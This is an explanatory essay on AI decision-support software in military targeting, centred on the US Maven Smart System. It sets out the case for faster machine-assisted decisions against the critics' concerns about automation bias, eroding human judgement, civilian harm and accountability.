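# Decision-support systems in military operations: speed, human judgement and misplaced trust

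## How decision-support systems enter a military decision

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives a person information, predictions or recommendations, while the person formally decides. Armed forces have used such tools for decades. Older ones follow fixed rules. For example, a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always returns the same answer for the same figures. Newer ones contain statistical models trained on large stores of images, text or phone records. Such a model may identify a vehicle in a satellite photograph, or estimate from someone's contacts how likely that person is to belong to an armed group. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, distinguish software that organises and presents data, software that forecasts and software that recommends a course of action, and note that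 many products do more than one of these.

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. If it mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system does no harm until a person accepts the output and acts on it (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*). Whether a person makes the decision to fire can depend on a setting. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire at the target that the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself.

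Military doctrines divide targeting work differently, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into a cycle of four overlapping phases: commanders set the aims, staffs identify targets and choose the means of attack, units find and attack the targets, and analysts assess the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, while decision-support software can be used in any phase. Blanchard and Bruun, however, regarded its use in setting the aims as largely aspirational in 2025. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work, so software that only sorts intelligence, with no link to any weapon, still affects which targets a commander sees.

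Staffs work through the cycle at two speeds. Deliberate targets are ones that planners choose in advance, such as a bridge listed months before a war. Dynamic targets appear during operations, and staffs must handle them in minutes or hours.

### One target through the cycle

The US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting is the Maven Smart System, built by the data-analytics company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to sort drone video by machine. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. It draws on official demonstrations, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents. These sources are better evidence of what the software can do than of how tired staff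 use it in a war.

Suppose a US command wants to stop an enemy's missile fire, and its staff are looking for mobile launchers. Drones and satellites send in more images than the analysts can review. Computer-vision models scan the images and draw a labelled yellow box round each object that resembles a launcher. An analyst then confirms or rejects each label. By this point the software has already influenced the result, because analysts focus on the boxes. If the models miss a launcher, analysts may not look at the stretch of road where it is.

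A labelled shape is weak evidence on its own. Before Maven, an analyst who wanted more evidence might have carried printouts from terminals in different places and compared them by hand. Maven now puts radar returns, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces on one map, which the military calls fusion. The version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. The analyst still has to judge whether the sources concern the same vehicle and whether they are independent, since two reports that come from the same informant should count as one.

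The analyst then nominates the launcher, or puts it forward for attack. In a public demonstration in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, did this with three mouse clicks, turning an object on the map into a formal detection and moving it into a workflow (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). For a planned campaign, nominations accumulate over a longer time. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), following an account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, describes an intelligence directorate that builds a database of thousands of possible targets and "no-strike" lists of buildings such as schools.

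Checking the nomination is a separate task. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied the exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven with its suppliers. In those exercises, soldiers practised narrowing the targets they had located to those that were lawful and valid. For the launcher, someone has to check whether the label is right, whether the vehicle is still there, and who lives or works beside it. Software can compare a location with a no-strike list very quickly, but the result depends on the list being accurate and complete. The software will give no warning about a new clinic if nobody has added it to the list.

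A specialist called a weaponeer matches the target with a munition. Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could make the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Staffs have long used software to estimate blast effects, the chance of destroying a target and the likely civilian harm. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, lists collateral damage estimation among the tasks that AI-enabled tools now perform or assist.

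A military lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the strike, but the commander makes the decision. The lawyer mostly sees the software's output indirectly, through the harm estimate and the target file, so an error the analysts missed may look like established fact by the time the lawyer starts advising. But one US company, according to Blanchard and Bruun, has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions that it had purportedly trained on texts including military doctrine and the law of war.

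The request for approval travels electronically up the chain of command. Maven's users share a live view of the battlefield, but their roles and security clearances determine how much of it they can see. For a deliberate target, planners turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff break the plan into air tasking orders for up to two days ahead. For a dynamic target such as the launcher, the user can go from detection to strike order in the same program. After the attack, analysts examine video and images to judge what it destroyed and whom it hurt. AI-enabled tools help produce these damage assessments, and Maven stores them. The staff may discover at this stage that the original label was wrong, if someone checks the label as well as whether the vehicle was destroyed.

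### Vision models and language models

Press accounts of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 often failed to distinguish between different parts of Maven. On the radio programme Science Friday, for example, the journalist Karen Hao summarised newspaper reports that Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, had analysed intelligence and identified targets to bomb. A large language model is a general-purpose system, trained on very large amounts of text and computer code, that answers questions and drafts documents in ordinary language. Maven uses separate computer-vision models to find objects such as a launcher in a photograph, and developers often train or adjust such models on images from the field in question.

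Palantir's documentation lists "computer-vision detections" and "generative AI" as separate capabilities of the platform, alongside target management, battlespace management, deliberate planning, and a tool for deciding which intelligence the United States may share with allies. CSIS names three language products. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload, Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets users build further functions without writing code. Officials say that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

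The language models also came late. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024, seven years after Project Maven began, that they would bring Claude to classified networks. The blogger benvanroo points out in *Measuring the Machines that Kill* that Maven already contained vision models, older language-processing models that extract names and other items from text, and Palantir's software for joining data. Forecast International concludes that Claude does not detect objects or directly recommend targets, and that Maven could run without it but would need more manual steps. Forecast International calls its own picture of the system's structure "somewhat speculative".

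That correction can go too far. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models, and can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. A language model used this way does not detect launchers itself, but it may affect which detections a staff pursues first. The public record supports neither the claim that Claude chose the targets in Iran nor the claim that it was only a file-search tool.

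The two kinds of model fail in different ways, so people have to check their output differently. A vision model may mistake a fuel truck for a launcher, or perform worse when conditions change. Probasco found that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed such a decline when the weather shifted, and worked with the developers to improve the algorithm. An analyst can often check a vision model's label by looking at the picture. A language model may produce a fluent summary that leaves out a doubt in the original report or adds a detail that no report contains. To catch these errors, the reader has to go back to the documents that the summary was meant to save them from reading.

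The Pentagon may change the supplier of Maven's language model and keep the rest of the system. In 2026 Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Claude, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which requires Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply their technology on classified networks, but CSIS could not determine which of their models, if any, would replace Claude in Maven.

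### From experiment to permanent programme

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. By January 2026 it had about 50,000, and by September more than 100,000, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Every US combatant command, a headquarters that directs operations in a region or a field such as transport, was already using it in March 2026, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). On 1 October the Marine Corps extended access from selected units to the whole service (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that NATO acquired a version in 2025 and that Poland signed a contract in November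 2026.

These totals include more than the people who choose targets. Stanley has said that the platform now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), and the Marines file routine situation reports through it. The growth shows that a large part of the US military now sees its own data through one company's software.

The Pentagon raised the ceiling on its main Maven Smart System contract from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make the system a "program of record" by the end of September. A program of record is a formally approved acquisition programme with a place in the Pentagon's budget, so its funding is steadier than an experiment's. The wider Maven programme had already become one after it moved to the geospatial agency in 2023, according to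 a 2024 Palantir press release that DefenseScoop (2026) quoted. For the 2027 fiscal year the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network.

Feinberg argued that the new status would bring rigorous testing and clear lines of accountability. The Pentagon has disclosed little that would let outsiders judge either. After President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", the office responsible for Maven became the Super Intelligence Office and removed most of its leaders from its website. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in late November its spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven programme.

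### What the approval is for

The person who approves an attack applies the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. The rule of distinction allows attackers to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to limit civilian harm, and to cancel an attack that proves unlawful.

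Whether a human check serves these rules depends partly on how the person treats the machine's output. Automation bias is relying on that output more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst shows it by confirming the box round the fuel truck without looking properly, or by assuming that a road without boxes is empty. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than the alternative. An analyst who has seen one absurd label may ignore the next fifty good ones. Calibrated trust means relying on the system according to how often it is right in the current conditions, so an analyst might trust the vision model in clear desert light but doubt it in snow. This requires knowing the error rates for desert and for snow, which a user may not have.

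Decision-support systems can also affect tempo, the rate at which a force makes and carries out decisions, for instance the number of targets it attacks in a day. When software saves a staff an hour of gathering data, they can spend that hour on the target in front of them or on another target. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because the interface lets people task the system and validate its labels. The interface makes checking possible, but whether people check, and how carefully, depends on staffing, training and time. RUSI found the degree of human oversight in the campaign in Iran unclear.

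Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that including people in the process does not guarantee the quality of their involvement, and that they may become "rubber stamps". In the extreme case, people lose control, meaning that they still formally approve decisions but can no longer understand, check, change or stop them in time. Few on either side want to go back to printouts and separate terminals. The two sides disagree about how far a force can shorten the human analysis between the yellow box and the commander's approval before that approval means little.

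## The case for faster decisions with machine help

Defenders of faster decisions say software gives commanders more time to think, because it takes over the watching, copying and searching that used to fill a staff's day. They include the Pentagon's leaders, Palantir, analysts at CSIS, and Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director.

### Too much data and too little time

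During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones carried more cameras than the military had trained analysts to watch, and some drones filmed round the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. CSIS found no precise public data on the military's backlog, so it offers a commercial comparison. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said one analyst would need 85 years to review the images the company collects in a day. At that rate, Maxar would need about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year to keep up, and the Pentagon collects far more than Maxar.

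One argument for machine help is that people get tired and miss things. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that when Maven began, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days searching drone video for tiny anomalies. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss a case in which five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. Cukor drew a general lesson from such cases. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), the presenter Mary Louise Kelly summed up his view that people at war are inefficient, get tired and get killed, and do better when machines help them.

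The vision models that the Maven team brought in to relieve these analysts worked badly at first. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson describes an early trial in Somalia. The models assessed each frame of video separately, so their labels flickered on and off, and they labelled far too much. The analysts soon stopped using them. The Maven team then sent someone who knew drone analysis to work alongside the analysts and adjust the display, and eventually an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had spotted. Manson adds that the technology remained "extremely shonky" for years. One good detection is weak evidence of accuracy, but it is an example of the help that supporters have in mind, with the machine scanning all the footage and directing analysts to the parts they should examine.

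As an intelligence officer during the wars in which roadside bombs were the main cause of US troop deaths, Cukor worked with analogue records and old programs that did not give him regular information about the bombs. He said in a March 2026 interview that before the new software, staff spent "like 3 percent of our time actually analyzing" and 97 percent gathering the data. Stanley describes the same problem in operations, where people moved detections by hand between "eight or nine systems".

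Cukor's percentages are an estimate from memory, but his argument does not depend on the exact split. Suppose staff spend 100 hours on a target, 97 gathering information and 3 analysing it, and software cuts the gathering to 47 hours. They can then spend 53 hours on analysis, or keep it at 3 hours and finish two targets in the time that one used to take. Cukor's complaint is a reason for the first choice, but the evidence that supporters cite mostly concerns the second.

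### The 18th Airborne Corps exercises

The best-known evidence comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps uses Maven. The exercises start with simple simulations and end with live rounds against practice targets. Probasco reports that the Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. More than 2,000 staff supported the 2003 cell, which is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history.

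Probasco's employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, says in its notice for *The Maven Smart System and the Future of Military AI* (2024) that the Corps can target artillery "just as efficiently" as the best unit in recent American history, with two thousand fewer people. To study how the Army and its suppliers built the software, Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The report gives no scoring method for the comparison with the 2003 cell, and no error rate for either cell.

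A hundredfold difference in staff would be impressive even if the scoring was generous. But the 2003 cell worked in a real war, with an enemy trying to hide and civilians nearby, while the Corps fired at practice targets. The figure of 20 also covers only the cell. At least 21 companies worked on the software, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises.

The exercises offer some evidence of judgement as well as speed. Operators switched algorithms off when they noticed that accuracy had fallen, as a force seeking calibrated trust should want. Army leaders have since set a goal of 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one.

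### Why a slow force loses

A missile launcher can fire and drive away. If a staff takes a day to approve an attack on it, aircraft may bomb an empty road while the launcher fires at someone else. Supporters of faster decisions argue that delay also gets people killed, both the force's own troops and the people it is defending. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said during the war with Iran that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US officials also value how quickly Maven selects new targets after a strike, because this speed gives the enemy no time to rebuild.

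In his March 2026 memo, Feinberg writes of maintaining a "data-driven decision advantage", and his colleagues have China in mind more than Iran. Bob Work, the deputy defence secretary who set up Project Maven, wanted processes fast enough to get ahead of a sophisticated opponent's thinking. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, goes further, claiming that a system which cuts the time from detection to destruction from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete (reported in Pigman, 2026, *AI at war*). Karp sells such a system. Adversaries can also buy or build one, but supporters think this strengthens the case, since a force that holds back may then face an opponent that has not.

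Ukraine is their most concrete example. In early 2022 the US European Command set up a targeting cell with help from the 18th Airborne Corps. The models were poor at recognising tanks and had not been adapted to snow, so the staff gathered new images and had suppliers retrain the models overnight. The Americans passed what they found to Ukrainian forces. Manson says the Ukrainians sometimes decided to send a weapon only seconds after an American detection.

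Officials have made several claims about how much time the software saves. Stanley told Congress that it had shortened targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement he said that synchronising targeting in Central Command's region had gone from taking weeks to taking hours, which presumably describes a different and larger task. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* gives "days to minutes" for the life of a target. Stanley does not say when his timing starts or stops. A few seconds may be enough to send a detection to a strike planner, but that would not show how long someone spent checking it.

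The most quoted estimates of the speed gain come from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson also says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the language models and 5,000 with them. This is again a fivefold increase, so the two claims may have the same origin and should not count as independent confirmation.

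Processing a target also differs from attacking it. US forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. If Maven really could process 5,000 a day, something else limited the pace of attacks, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions or the time people took to approve them. In that case, staff could have spent longer examining many targets without reducing the number attacked.

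Palantir wants to automate more of the steps around a person's approval of a target. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, based on conversations with the company, that a person can approve a target and the software then connects sensor and weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on with a phone or tablet.

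### Sparing civilians and friendly forces

A commander choosing a strike needs to know where civilians and friendly troops are, and CSIS argues that Maven helps by showing this information in the same interface as the target. Manson describes a strike in Afghanistan in 2001, when the device US troops were using to call it in ran out of battery. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans. A shared map would have given someone else a chance to notice the error. It could also protect a school or a hospital, if the map is up to date. On the first day of the war with Iran, US forces struck a school, reportedly because their intelligence was old.

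Lewis and Ilachinski make the most detailed humanitarian case in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022). They work at CNA, a US research organisation that has analysed about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. In about half of the cases in Afghanistan, the US military had mistaken civilians for a valid target, although it had assumed that civilians died because they were close to one. A more precise bomb does not protect civilians who have been misidentified, because the crew is aiming at them.

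Lewis and Ilachinski suggest starting with four kinds of alert. Drone operators often zoom in just before firing and lose sight of the surroundings, so software could monitor the area around a target and warn the crew when more people appear. It could compare the latest images with those used to estimate civilian harm, and flag a change such as extra cars beside a building. It could detect when a crew is no longer following the vehicle they started with. It could also detect a red cross or red crescent that a crew has missed. These narrow tasks suit vision models, and the alerts direct attention to things that people overlook when they are concentrating on a target.

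Lewis and Ilachinski apply the idea to the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. The crew believed they were attacking a suicide bomber, but the driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, including children. Analysts routinely treat a visit to a suspicious address as evidence of a threat, but Lewis and Ilachinski point out that the military had no matching process for evidence of innocence, such as the car's reported stop at the aid organisation's premises. Software could have looked for such places and warned of people entering the courtyard. It might still have failed, because a vision model would have had the same poor video as the crew. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Margulies, 2023) notes the Air Force Inspector General's conclusion that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake.

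These are proposals, as is the suggestion in RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) that large general-purpose models could fill gaps in human cognition that lead to civilian harm. Australian forces had tested the recognition of protected symbols in field experiments, but in 2022 Lewis and Ilachinski saw no military trying to field tools for their value in protecting civilians. The improvement they document came from other methods. From 2009, commanders in Afghanistan used records of past incidents to change their orders on air strikes and checkpoints, and civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year.

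Some measures that protect civilians take time. Lewis and Ilachinski recommend "tactical patience", which means using whatever time the situation allows to verify a target. In one of their examples, a helicopter crew saw two figures digging in a road and suspected that they were planting a bomb. The crew did not have to fire at once, so they moved to another angle and saw that the figures were children. Software could support such patience by pausing an attack when new people appear. The humanitarian argument therefore supports machine help, but it favours faster attacks only when the speed does not reduce protection for civilians.

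The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts part of this case in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. Commanders have to assess information from all available sources, and the ICRC concedes that well-designed and properly used systems "may offer benefits" in doing so. It adds that people need time to deliberate and a way to check the output against another source, and that a single system's output is unlikely to be a sufficient basis for a legal judgement.

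### Output and accuracy

The main objection to the case for speed is that its figures count staff, hours and targets, not correct decisions. A staff that handles five times as many targets with the same error rate makes five times as many mistakes, and the error rate may rise if people check less. Stanley wrote that advanced AI can sift data "faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone", but he gave no error rates. General Erik Kurilla, who championed Maven at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, encouraged this emphasis by measuring the project's progress in targeting efficiency. Jon Bateman, who worked at the Pentagon in Maven's early years, compares today's target totals with the body counts that misled the Pentagon in earlier wars.

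Supporters can answer that the older, slower process was not accurate either. Probasco calls the manual version "riddled with inefficiencies and the potential for errors", and the misidentifications in Afghanistan support this. Critics therefore cannot assume that a slower staff makes fewer mistakes. The old errors left room for improvement, but they are not evidence that Maven is more accurate.

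Stanley argues that people and machines make different mistakes and can catch each other's. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), he says that software should do the fast processing while a person supplies context and legal judgement, which would "drastically reduce the errors". The Pentagon declined to give the outlet specific examples from Iran. Manson has also heard the argument that Maven could improve accountability because it tags every piece of data, which lets an investigator trace how a target reached the commander. To judge whether staff vet targets properly, she says, outsiders would need to know how long staff spend on each decision and how many sources they use to confirm it.

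Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024 gives one indication of where the time savings come from. Maven's developers counted six points in their decision cycle that involved a person. The software was replacing people at three of them and turning the person into a supervisor at a fourth. A person still made the final decision to strike. Manson does not say in her interview with Hendrix which three points these were. If people had been searching and copying there, the software was reducing Cukor's 97 per cent, as he intended, but if they had been checking, some of the time saved came from the other 3 per cent.

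## The case that human judgement is being lost, and the reply that institutions are at fault

Several groups of critics, most of them lawyers or scholars of war, think that people already exercise too little judgement in the targeting process. They include legal staff at the ICRC, Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University and Marta Bo of the Asser Institute in The Hague, Anna Nadibaidze and Ingvild Bode's group at the University of Southern Denmark, and the Italian scholars Daniele Amoroso, Diego Mauri and Guglielmo Tamburrini. They generally want limits on decision-support software, not a ban. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) challenge the common assumption that the software merely assists its users. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the user's role, when in many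 cases it seems to weaken it.

The lawyers, former officials and political scientists who reply to this argument accept that armed forces make terrible mistakes, but they blame commanders, rules and record-keeping more than software.

### How judgement could erode

The critics' argument starts with what the user sees. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, imagines a screen full of buildings and heat signatures, aircraft with minutes of fuel left, and software that highlights one building. The commander is free to choose another building, or none, but will probably think mainly about the highlighted one. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, explain this focus with two ideas from the psychology of judgement. People tend to build a story from the information in front of them and neglect what is missing, which the psychologist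 Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is". They also tend to stay close to the first suggestion they receive, which psychologists call anchoring. A list of proposed targets is already on the screen, but an analyst has to look for reasons to reject one of them.

These habits also occur without software. An intelligence officer who briefs a commander on a single building narrows the choice too. Amoroso and colleagues infer that the psychology applies to targeting, but they have no measurements from a targeting staff. Software can add a chain of outputs, and Zhou and Greipl, writing for the ICRC in 2024, warn that one error can cascade when several tools build on each other's results. Suppose a vision model labels a fuel truck as a launcher. A second tool may then rank the truck as an urgent target, and a third may recommend a missile for it. The officer who approves the attack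 sees three outputs that agree, but all three depend on the same wrong label.

The critics also argue that the outputs arrive faster than anyone can question them. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between time pressure that comes from the situation and time pressure that superiors create. Their example of the first kind is nuclear early warning, where a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Supporters of AI hope that faster detection will give leaders more time to think. But a false alarm could start a nuclear war, so staff would have to verify each alert, which could use up the time gained. If a model detected a launch three minutes sooner and staff needed five extra minutes to check it, leaders would have two minutes less than before. Staff must verify alerts from older systems too, so the argument works only if a learned model is harder to check. Amoroso and colleagues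 give two reasons to think it is: its workings are opaque, and it can make errors that no person would make.

Their example of pressure from superiors is Israel's campaign in Gaza, where the army reportedly used a system called Gospel to propose targets and another called Lavender to mark people as suspected fighters. Anonymous Israeli sources told the magazines +972 and Local Call that target production had risen from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. Another complained that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

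If superiors count approved targets, an analyst who spends an hour on one target and then rejects it has nothing to show for the hour. An analyst who wrongly overrides a recommendation will also take the blame, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the system. These incentives are the most persuasive mechanism the critics describe, because even an analyst who reasoned correctly and knew exactly how often the software was wrong would have reasons to approve quickly.

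The evidence that human judgement was lost in Gaza is disputed testimony from anonymous sources. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. Even on that account, some judgement has moved from individual cases to the setting of a general threshold. A commander who lowers the required confidence makes one decision, which the software can then apply to thousands of people whom the commander has never considered individually.

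Judgement about proportionality can be lost in the same way. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), Dorsey discusses the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which the United States and some of its allies have used. It is the number of expected civilian deaths below which an officer may approve a strike without asking a higher authority. With a cut-off of five, an officer could approve a strike expected to kill four civilians but would have to refer one expected to kill six. The legal test, however, is whether the harm would be excessive for the particular target. Four deaths might be excessive in an attack on a single guard but not in an attack on a missile battery about to fire at a city.

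Dorsey fears that officers come to treat the cut-off as the answer to the legal question, and that software makes this worse by producing precise-looking estimates very quickly, though she says the habit of reducing such judgements to numbers is older than AI. The cut-off makes attacks easier to approve, but a number can also be used to restrain commanders. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a proposal he developed with Yuval Shany, another Israeli law professor, to presume that a software-assisted strike is illegal if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold.

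Another worry is that responsibility spreads across so many people and programs that nobody can be held to account. The analyst assumes the database is current, the lawyer relies on the analyst's file, and the commander relies on the lawyer. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, expect investigators to find it harder to trace who knew what, though they do not think legal responsibility disappears. Four months after the strike on the school in Minab, the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings of its investigation, according to the Associated Press' *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren 4 months ago* (2026). This does not necessarily confirm the worry, because a government can stay silent about any strike, however it chose the target.

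Shereshevsky is more troubled that these systems could lead to far more destruction than before, even if they make no mistakes and every attack is lawful. The law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but does not require armed forces to attack every lawful target. They have often held back, partly for moral or practical reasons and partly because they could not find and process more targets. He contrasts a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with a system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Dorsey and Luke Moffett make a similar point in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), arguing that the new systems result in "not necessarily more accurate targeting, but more targets".

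Shereshevsky presents this as theory and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software. They might attack as many targets as their staff could find by hand. His argument still identifies a problem that the usual debate about errors misses, because a perfectly accurate system would make the problem worse.

### Wrong strikes before AI

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, begins with two US strikes in Afghanistan, one that hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the Kabul drone strike of 2021. She argues that in both cases the operators interpreted ambiguous information as evidence for what they already believed. Georgia Tech (2026) describes an earlier case, a US sensor network in the Vietnam War that decoys often misled.

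The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade involved several of the failures that critics now associate with AI. The historian Baker (2026) recounts it in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, drawing on the work of Jon Lindsay, who served as a US Navy intelligence officer in the Kosovo war. NATO's commander had demanded 2,000 targets, and the CIA nominated a Yugoslav government supply office. Analysts had its street address but no coordinates, so they estimated the position from three outdated maps. They chose the wrong building, about 300 metres away, and the attack killed three Chinese journalists. The State Department knew the embassy had moved to that building, but the military's database still had the old location.

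The staff had no machine-learning system. They were working to a quota with an outdated database, and reviewers missed the mistake because each review relied on the one before it and repeated its error. On the night of the attack, an analyst telephoned headquarters with doubts, but when officers asked him about collateral damage he could not name a specific concern, and they went ahead.

Those who blame institutions find the same causes today. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), Albergotti, a journalist at Semafor, reports former military officials' view that analysts missed changes in satellite images of Minab and left an old entry on a target list. Rules can also be loose, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* points out that US doctrine makes target vetting, a check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence,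 optional. On staffing, Crootof recalls that the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm in 2022 and hired about 166 people for it. Under Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, the department dropped the policies and eliminated the posts.

On this view, blaming the software excuses the people who made these choices. Baker writes that calling the school strike an "AI problem" gives those people "a place to hide". Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that the error critics attribute to the software is really human, unless written procedures require operators to follow recommendations without thinking. Crootof adds that the law leaves a gap for accidents. If nobody acted wilfully, nobody is criminally liable, and no rule guarantees compensation to the victims. That gap long predates AI, which weakens the claim that software has made responsibility disappear.

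Wrong strikes have happened without AI, but this history cannot establish whether AI makes them more or less common, because that would require error rates from before and after its introduction. The exception that Kahn and colleagues allow is also broader than it looks. Staff with no written order to accept recommendations uncritically may still learn that their superiors reward approval, as the sources in Gaza describe. People in institutions also choose how the software is designed, including what the screen highlights, whether it shows the age of a record, and how many clicks a rejection takes. Holding the institution responsible therefore means holding it responsible for the software too.

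In its report of the former officials' account of Minab, Semafor says that AI would have been unlikely to make the analysts' mistake, but nobody has shown that the available software would have caught it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who oversaw Project Maven, told Semafor that users may come to rely too much on machine outputs and cut short human review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a later Bloomberg investigation into an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. If their account is right, the software contributed to the strike but was not the only cause.

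The USS Vincennes is another case that both sides should use with care, because accounts conflict over what the ship's Aegis combat system showed. In 1988 this US cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crootof writes that Aegis labelled the airliner as a fighter jet and that the crew deferred to the system. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. In both accounts, the crew fired despite having information that should have made them doubt their conclusion.

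### Old failures at a higher speed

Woodcock and Dorsey offer a middle position in their July 2026 post on Opinio Juris, a blog about international law. They say the debate should not centre on whether an AI system mistook a school for a military building. In their view, software amplifies and entrenches an institution's existing failures. Dorsey is one of the leading critics, so this is more a version of the critics' case that accepts much of the reply than a neutral compromise.

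The process Woodcock and Dorsey describe begins with a wrong record in a database, which does little damage as long as few people act on it. A targeting platform then shows the record alongside recent images and reports, where it looks just as reliable. Because staff now handle many more targets, they spend less time on each and are less likely to check where the record came from. Eventually this pace seems normal. Lawyers judge commanders partly by what a reasonable commander would have done, so if every commander works this fast, a brief check may come to count as reasonable. Woodcock and Dorsey therefore defend what engineers call friction, the delays that give people time to doubt and verify.

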